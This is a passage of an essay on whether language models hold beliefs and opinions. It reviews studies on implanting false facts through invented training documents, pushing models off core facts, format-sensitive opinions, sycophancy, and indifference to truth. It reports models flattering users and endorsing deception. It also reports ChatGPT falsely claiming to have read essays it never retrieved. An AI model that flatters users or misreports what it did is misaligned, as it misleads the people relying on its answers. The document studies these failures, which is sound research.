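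The first method is to ask the model for a number. Because the program samples its text at random, the same model may output 80% in one run and 60% in the next.

Researchers can instead ask a question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70% probability and "no" 30% at temperature 1. It will say "yes" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. It would be odd if an operator could make the model more confident by lowering the temperature.

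The remaining method reads the probabilities of tokens directly, but these measure how likely each piece of text is to come next, not how confident the model is in a claim. A model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" 55%, "The" 25% and "It" 20% because it could begin its reply in any of these ways, so none of these figures is its confidence that Paris is the capital.

These objections show that a single number needs checking, but not that every measurement is worthless. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models reported predicted the models' decisions well, which would be surprising if the reports were mostly noise. An interpretationist would count that as most of what it takes to have a degree of belief. Someone who thinks confidence is an inner state would still want to know what the reported number corresponds to inside the model.

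### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied belief by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 falsehoods, one at a time. Some were plausible news items, and others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. The researchers compared putting the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true.

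They then checked whether the model acted on the claim. One model, which had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The researchers also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

Editing the weights worked badly throughout. The prompted model used the claim in its tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Training on documents produced beliefs that usually survived pressure, except for the most absurd ones. The model trained this way sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference in a second model. The belief about gravity was less consistent, since the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a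 text that stated it.

Standard truth probes classified most of the claims as true both after training on documents and after prompting, so they missed a difference that the arguments revealed. In a smaller model, the researchers searched for a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one that caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They add that this separation need not mean disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

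Later work has tested the limits of these methods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes a model take facts in its prompt more seriously, though the model still gives them up when a user keeps pushing back. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to give a model a belief about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward without doing it properly. According to its subtitle, this did not protect the model from the wider misbehaviour that training on reward hacking can cause. A model may therefore express a belief that lacks the effects its trainers hoped for.

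The cake experiment is good evidence that a model can hold a false claim about as firmly as many true ones. It also shows that how steady a belief is reveals little about where it came from or whether it is correct. Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual claims, so we don't know whether the same is true of values.

### Pressure on basic facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of facts that hardly anyone doubts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution happened, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, or used its earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the facts.

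Some of the older models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that friends should trust each other. Others agreed that the Earth is flat after admitting that they could not verify scientific sources themselves. Some of the newer models resisted longer and rejected tactics that had worked before, but Sokol and colleagues still found ways to make them abandon the tested beliefs.

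The researchers counted a model as giving way if it either accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement, but these are very different failures. A philosophy student who can't answer a skeptic may well say she no longer knows whether the Earth is round, and then book a flight as usual. But people don't start naming a different city as Spain's capital to please a friend. The researchers were also looking for any conversation that would make a model give way, so their examples don't show how often an ordinary one would.

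Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which beliefs would move. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" somewhat plausible. The belief about Oslo is then less secure. They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = share of the other claims x that the model does not reject for which Pr(P given x) > t

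Here t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. If there are 200 such claims, and the probability of P stays above t when the researchers add any one of 150 of them, γ is 0.75. The researchers estimated the probabilities by using a probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Across 12 models, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenge than more stable beliefs of equal probability. This is encouraging because a measure taken inside the model predicted how its beliefs would shift in conversation. But the measure is open to the same doubts as other truth probes. The probe also sorts claims into true, false and neither, so a claim can count as believed with a probability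 only just above one third.

### Opinions that change with the format

Sokol and colleagues cite research in which models gave reasonably consistent answers on simple factual topics when the wording, language or format changed, but less consistent ones on controversial topics. One example is the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz in which users must choose one of four degrees of agreement or disagreement with each of 62 statements about politics and society. Researchers have given it to language models and reported the models' politics.

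Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much those reports depended on the method. Models often avoid choosing an option, so researchers had added instructions that forced them to choose. The answers changed when Röttger and colleagues reworded those instructions, slightly paraphrased the statements, or let models answer in their own words. Few users ask an assistant to pick one of four options about their country's economy, so the open-ended answers are probably more relevant.

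Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*. Changes in format that should not matter shifted the results considerably. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's outlook had erratic effects.

### A worked example: the order of the options

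Suppose a researcher asks a model whether most zoos should close. It agrees in 9 of 10 runs when "agree" is the first option and in 4 of 10 when "agree" is the last. Its answers changed with the order of the options, so the 65% average may not mean that the model mildly favours closing zoos.

A model with a mild opinion would agree about 65% of the time in both orders, and its chance of agreeing at least 9 times in the first set of runs and at most 4 times in the second would be under 1%. So the order almost certainly matters, and the 65% average describes neither version of the question. The average also depends on how often the researcher used each order. With three times as many runs of the first version, it would have been about 78%.

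The same results could come from a fairly strong opinion. If the model picks the first option in half of all runs and agrees 80% of the time in the other half, it will agree in 90% of runs when "agree" comes first (50% plus half of 80%) and in 40% when "agree" comes last.

A model with no opinion about zoos could also produce these results. In the half of the runs where the order has no effect, the model may tend to say "agree", as many people do in surveys. The researcher can check this by asking whether most zoos should stay open. If the model again agrees 9 times with one order and 4 times with the other, it has a habit of agreeing and no stance on zoos. If the results reverse, there is some evidence that the model has an opinion, even though the order also affects its answers.

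### Preferences that fit together

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each outcome has an average value and some random variation:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((average value of x − average value of y) / combined spread)

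Φ converts a difference into a probability, so a difference of zero gives 50%. If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of values would fit them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and that the largest models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They also reported disturbing preferences, such as GPT-4o valuing lives in some countries more than in others.

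This is hard to explain if models have nothing like preferences. But the researchers averaged over the two orders in which the options could appear, so a steady 65% looks the same in the fit as 90% in one order and 40% in the other. They also made the models choose one option. When Khan and colleagues repeated a comparison of lives and allowed the answer that the two were equal, GPT-4o mostly gave that answer. The forced choices may be consistent with one another and still overstate how much the model favours one life over another.

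For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied people's conversations with Claude instead of asking it survey questions. They took 700,000 conversations from one week and kept about 308,000 that called for some judgement. Claude then labelled the values expressed in its own replies, which produced a list of 3,307. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Others, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

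These conversations are much closer to ordinary use than the Political Compass Test. The variation by subject isn't a sign of unsteadiness, since a doctor also emphasises different values when discussing a diagnosis than when discussing a bill. But Claude was not asked the same question in different ways, so the study shows which values Claude tends to express but not how firmly it holds them.

### Agreeing with the user

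Sycophancy is the best-documented way models' opinions shift. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that assistants tended to agree with a user's stated position whether or not it was true, probably because raters in post-training preferred agreeable replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone.

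Training a model never to change its answer would be the wrong remedy, because new evidence sometimes calls for a change. Sokol and colleagues also cite research on how models revise conclusions when they receive new evidence. Even large models performed near chance, both changing correct answers and keeping answers they should have changed.

One could test an assistant's opinion about zoos by varying the user and the argument separately. The user is a zookeeper in some conversations and an animal-rights campaigner in others. Half of each group present good evidence that breeding programmes have saved several species, and the rest present none. The assistant is responding to reasons if its answer changes only with the evidence, and flattering the user if it changes only with the user's job. Both seem likely to have some effect, and the size of each effect would be more informative than a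 verdict on whether the model "has opinions".

Such an experiment would still not reveal whether the assistant keeps a private opinion while it flatters the zookeeper, as people often do. A truth probe might give a hint about a factual claim, but researchers have no similar probe for whether zoos should close, because they have no agreed answers to train it on.

### Whether an instilled opinion can be the model's own

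Even if post-training gave the assistant a perfectly steady opinion about zoos, one may object that the opinion would belong to the company, which chose the training data and could reverse the opinion next month.

People don't choose where their opinions come from either. Someone who grew up among vegetarians and thinks eating meat is wrong has an opinion of her own, even if she would have thought otherwise in a different family. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, however she acquired it. His critics answer with cases of manipulation. If a scientist secretly rewired someone overnight to love zoos and to endorse loving them, many people would deny that this attitude was hers.

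Training may resemble the rewiring more than the upbringing in one respect, since engineers adjust the weights directly and the model has no say. But the rewiring replaced the victim's settled outlook, while a base model can write as a zoo director or as an activist and has no settled opinion for post-training to override. The comparison with manipulation is stronger when a company retrains an assistant that already had a steady view.

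So an opinion that comes from training can still be the model's own. That depends more on whether the opinion guides advice in new cases, whether the assistant can give reasons that actually affect its answers, and whether better reasons would change the opinion. Current assistants seem to meet these conditions only in part, as their sycophancy suggests.

### Indifference to truth

A harsher criticism also comes from Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from bullshitters. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models are bullshitters, because they are designed to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's errors, since it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally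 fails. In their view, the same process produces both true and false sentences, with no concern for truth.

In "ChatGPT is Bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate the objection that a program has no attitude toward truth. "Soft" bullshit, in their terms, requires only a lack of concern for truth, and they think ChatGPT produces at least that. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether it has intentions.

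Herrmann and Levinstein give the best reply, though they were answering a more general skepticism about belief. Even if a model is trained only to produce plausible text, it may track the truth as a means of doing so. If models have truth directions and use them, their output isn't indifferent to truth the way a random sentence generator's is.

Hicks and colleagues could answer that being sensitive to truth is different from caring about it. A salesman may know his product's faults and mention them only when it helps him make a sale. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a measurement in *Machine Bullshit*. Their index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between what a model appears to believe and what it claims. It is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose after they trained models on ratings of user satisfaction.

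This kind of index needs a trustworthy measure of what the model believes, so all the difficulties with probes and reported confidence apply to it too. Still, it makes indifference to truth a matter of degree that depends on training. A model rewarded mainly for pleasing people may have the correct figures on a zoo's failing breeding programme and still tell a zookeeper that the programme is a success.

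## Why engineers, philosophers and skeptics judge the same behaviour differently

An engineer, a philosopher and a skeptic could read about every experiment described so far, agree on all the numbers, and still disagree about whether the assistant understands balloons or has an opinion about zoos. They disagree partly because they use words differently, but some disagreement would remain even if they used them the same way.

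### The missing part of the question

Chen and colleagues want any claim about understanding to specify the system, the target and the relation between them. Disputes about language models often leave this relation vague. The paper describes two basic accounts of it. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, such as its representations and algorithms, while on an ability-based account it depends on what the system can do. Either account may add requirements about the system's experience or about its history (it must have acquired its abilities or inner structure through the right causal connection to the target).

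The requirement about history is the least familiar. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another person, Alex B., has never used the program, but she is so similar to Alex that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the program understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on its history, because its inner structure and abilities would be the same in either case.

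Judgements of the same system can change with the account of understanding used. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, ranks above the formula in EQUATION if understanding is just a score on one test, but below it if performance on new times or inner structure counts. A requirement about history could favour LOOK-UP again, because its table is directly connected to falling objects if people filled it by dropping real objects through air, while the origin of EQUATION is unspecified. A requirement about experience would not separate the two programs.

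The verdict can also depend on which system is being judged. If a model wrongly predicts how a balloon in a car will move when the car turns left, but gets it right after running a small physics simulation, the model and simulator together may understand the problem even if the model alone doesn't. Commercial products make it harder to tell which system answered, because some send different questions to different models without telling the user.

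Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal layers that correspond to features of anxiety, another cites excellent test scores, a third cites the system's history, and the fourth cites whether it has experience. They will talk past each other until they say which account of understanding they have in mind. This is good advice, but Chen and colleagues don't try to say which account to choose. Their framework also has no obvious place for the skeptics' demand for answerability. Being answerable depends partly on other people holding you to what you said, while the four accounts concern your own inner structure, abilities, history and experience.

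### Three readings of the balloon and the zoo

An engineer counts the assistant's explanation of the balloon as one correct answer and wants to know how many other questions the assistant would get right. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding as the ability to answer the questions within some scope. Nobody can ask all of them, but an answer with an explanation in effect answers many similar questions. For example, if the air piles up behind the balloon when the car accelerates, it should pile up in front when the car brakes, and the balloon should drift back. The engineer would still check, because models often misapply concepts they have defined correctly.

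A real model's attempt at a similar question shows why one correct answer can be hard to interpret. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes a model's written reasoning about a balloon in a turning vehicle. The model began correctly, with air piling up on the outer side and pushing the balloon inward. It then backtracked and suggested, wrongly, that balloons move toward high pressure. Finally it recalled that in "the classic" puzzle the balloon leans toward the inside of the turn, and adopted that answer. Someone marking only the direction would give it full marks, but someone looking for a working model of air pressure would be less impressed, because the model used a remembered puzzle to overrule a mistake it had just made about pressure. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer, so the transcript isn't enough to decide between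 these judgements. The model also didn't do well on the whole task, because it labelled the events as turns and left out acceleration and braking.

A philosopher may start by separating questions that the engineer doesn't need to separate. If the words in the assistant's sentences about air pressure inherit their meaning from human speakers, the sentences can be true whether or not the assistant understands them. Whether the assistant believes them depends on whether belief requires a particular inner state or only behaviour that one can predict by ascribing the belief. She will probably spend longer on the zoo example, where the assistant writes "I put that too strongly". This is a claim about its own earlier opinion, and if it had no such opinion, the claim is false, even if it is tactful. It is also unclear whether "I" refers to the network, the conversation or the character.

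The skeptic thinks the user supplies most of the understanding in this conversation, since the assistant has never felt a car accelerate. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate this kind of objection with the word "tickle". A model can relate the word to other words but has never had the sensation. The skeptic can grant that the balloon explanation is useful, as an encyclopedia article would be. She is more worried about the zookeeper, who may believe afterwards that someone has considered his work and come to respect it.

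All three can criticise the reply to the zookeeper. The engineer thinks the user's job should not have changed the answer, a fault that better training might remove. The philosopher sees evidence that the assistant either had no settled opinion or hid the one it had. The skeptic would expect such a reply from a system that was never committed to anything it wrote.

### What each wants the word for

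The table gives a typical member of each group. The skeptics vary most.

| | Takes as evidence | Would need to see, to change their mind | Wants the word for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who thinks a model understands | Correct answers to new and altered questions | Errors that follow the question's wording instead of the facts | Building and testing systems |
| Philosopher of mind | How well beliefs predict behaviour, and which inner states represent something | A simpler description that predicts as well, or an inner state that turns out to do no work | A theory of mind that covers people, animals and machines |
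| Skeptic | The lack of a link to the world, a body, commitments or experience | The missing element, if a machine could have it | Preventing misplaced trust |

A new experiment could change some of these people's minds but not others'. A skeptic who follows Harnad would have to take a robot seriously if it connected its words to what it sensed. Searle holds that no program is enough for understanding, so no test of a language model could change his mind, though an objection to the Chinese room argument might. Philosophers also disagree about the value of evidence from inside a model. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods which map beliefs and desires onto inner states are too fragile to settle the matter without a basis in behaviour. A philosopher who agrees will often run the same tests as an engineer.

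The last column partly explains why the groups choose different accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ability-based account suits a system used as a tool, since its users mainly want it to work. Someone who studies a chess program to learn how it wins may prefer a model-based account. For a system that acts as a therapist or companion, history and experience plausibly matter more.

The skeptic's concern about trust is serious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a "striking increase" in how often people attribute minds to AI systems, and Mitchell and Krakauer point out that understanding affects how far we can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases, care for the elderly and teach children. But these jobs don't all require the same kind of understanding. A passenger needs the car to respond sensibly on a road that nobody tested, which depends on its abilities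 and perhaps its inner structure. Whether the car experiences anything makes little difference to her safety, so a skeptic who says a machine must have conscious experience before it may drive needs a reason other than safety. An old man who talks to a machine every evening, however, may care a great deal whether it experiences anything.

### The experts do not divide by profession

These three readers are types, and researchers' views don't divide neatly by profession. The best-known figure for expert opinion comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing. Respondents had to agree or disagree that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

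Michael and colleagues report results for only 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues. The two sides therefore differed by only a handful of people. These 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The survey over-represented the United States, home to 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association.

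The wording limits what the result can show. The statement was about what some model could do in principle, so a researcher could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. The four options ran from "agree" to "disagree" with no neutral point, and the instructions told people with even a slight preference to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree". People could also reject the question as ill-posed or say they weren't informed enough. An even split may therefore include many people with no strong view. Because the survey didn't define "understand", two researchers with identical expectations about future models could have given opposite answers. The survey closed in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and opinion may have shifted since.

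More recent statements are just as divided, though many are about intelligence rather than understanding. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said large language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted "Nobel-level" research from AI within two years. A robotics group at Brown University (2026) compares language models to very sophisticated "calculators" for words and denies that they are truly intelligent. In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, concluded that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as concluding this "by reasonable standards", so a critic could accept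 their evidence but reject those standards.

Philosophers disagree at least as widely. Cappelen and Dever credit ChatGPT with knowledge, desires and plans. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that ChatGPT's words mean nothing because ChatGPT lacks the right intentions, but accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Stone and Stojnić hold that the words have meaning but think Cappelen and Dever credit ChatGPT with too much.

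Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Yann LeCun among the critics of language models, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi among the more optimistic. A researcher's field is a poor guide to their conclusion, though it may be a better guide to the kind of evidence they cite.

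The names of the camps can mislead. *Deflating Deflationism* uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate, and "deflationism" for the denial of that view. Under these definitions, someone who attributes just one very thin belief about kidneys to a model is an inflationist, as are Cappelen and Dever.

### Forbidding the word "understand"

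William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

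In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes a test for less clear cases. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words. If they can't, it was probably verbal. The result depends on who is arguing, so the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another.

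Take an engineer who identifies understanding with reliable ability, and a skeptic who also requires experience. Both think that the assistant can explain the balloon and would get the altered questions right, and both think that it feels nothing. Chalmers would have them replace "understanding" with two new terms:

- understanding₁: reliably answering questions about a subject
- understanding₂: understanding₁ together with the experience of comprehension

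They agree that the assistant has understanding₁ of the balloon and lacks understanding₂, so on this point their dispute is verbal. If the skeptic instead follows Bender and Koller and expects the assistant to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, the two disagree about what it will do, and forbidding the word makes this easier to see. With the word gone, at least the following disagreements remain among the people in this debate:

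| Remaining disagreement | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Will the assistant get the balloon right when the car brakes or turns, or when the gas is heavier than air? | Empirical | New questions that change one detail at a time |
| Does one mechanism inside the model produce those answers, or do many separate rules? | Empirical | Interventions on its activations |
| How much can a system learn about the world from text alone? | Empirical | Training models on different kinds of data and comparing them |
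| Does the assistant's answer about zoos depend on the user's evidence or the user's job? | Empirical | Varying the two separately |
| Is the hidden number behind a model's probabilities and decisions a belief or only an estimate? | Verbal for some pairs | Forbidding "belief" as well |
| Can words have meaning when nobody meant anything by them? | Philosophical | Arguments about names, copies and new sentences |
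| Can running a program ever be enough for a state to be about something? | Philosophical | A better account of what makes a state about anything |
| Does the model experience anything? | Philosophical and empirical | A theory of consciousness with independent support |

The empirical disagreements can sometimes be settled, at least for a particular model. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test that presents an argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote, and asks which of two statements fits it. The early transformer BERT did almost as well as people. Then one research group noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these clues no longer worked, BERT's score fell to about chance. An engineer and a skeptic can both accept that BERT had not been following the arguments, even if they disagree about what understanding is.

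Mitchell and Krakauer pose three key questions of different kinds. The first, whether it is a category error to talk of understanding in language models, is mostly philosophical. The second, whether the models form something like the causal concepts that people use, is largely empirical. The third is whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations "spurious" if they alone gave a system abilities equivalent to human understanding. This question is close to verbal, since it supposes that everyone already knows how the system works and what it can do.

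The question about experience shows a limit of the test. Chalmers allows that some words express concepts so basic that we can't state our disagreement without them. If we forbid "experience", "conscious", "feel" and every synonym, the engineer and the skeptic may have nothing left to say about whether the model feels anything, but it would be wrong to conclude that their dispute was only about words.

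A verbal dispute may still be worth having. As Chalmers points out, whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people treat it, even when they agree on what happened. A company that advertises an assistant that "understands you" may lead customers to expect loyalty, discretion or sympathy, when its engineers meant only that the assistant scores well at summarising long conversations. A skeptic can reasonably object to the advertisement without disputing the scores.

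### Reporting errors and defining lies

Which account of understanding people choose affects how they should report a model's mistakes. "The model doesn't understand buoyancy" leaves readers to guess what went wrong. A more useful report might state, to use invented numbers, that a particular version without tools correctly answered 19 of 20 buoyancy questions about accelerating cars but only 6 of 20 about braking cars. Readers can use this whichever account they hold, and developers can see what to fix.

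Van Dijk recommends asking a model the same question several times and in different wordings, because a single output is a poor estimate of what it can do. Probabilities also help distinguish between models that get a question wrong, since one that puts 51% on the wrong answer has come much closer than one that puts 99% on it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that even the most capable systems will fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, so such an error doesn't by itself refute general intelligence. It also argues that a brilliant result on one type of task doesn't establish broad ability. A hospital should still care about an odd error that could recur with its patients, whatever the error implies about intelligence.

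The word "lie" also requires an explicit choice of definition. ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of essays it had never retrieved. This was false, so it was a lie if any false statement counts as one. On stricter definitions, whether ChatGPT lied depends on what it believed, and perhaps also on whether it aimed to deceive. Keller and Eisenmann observe that an agent can intentionally create a false belief in someone only if it understands that others can have false beliefs.

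In conversation, people can set this disagreement aside once they agree on what ChatGPT did. People who write laws, contracts or safety tests have to choose what the words mean, because, as Chalmers says of legal terms generally, something then depends on the word. Enforcing a rule against falsely claiming to have opened a file requires only a record of which files the system opened. Enforcing a rule against lying, in the sense of stating what one believes to be false, requires a measure of belief that still works when the model is under pressure. A customer who lost money because of a false answer may need only the first kind of rule, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model is concealing its plans has to ask what it believes.
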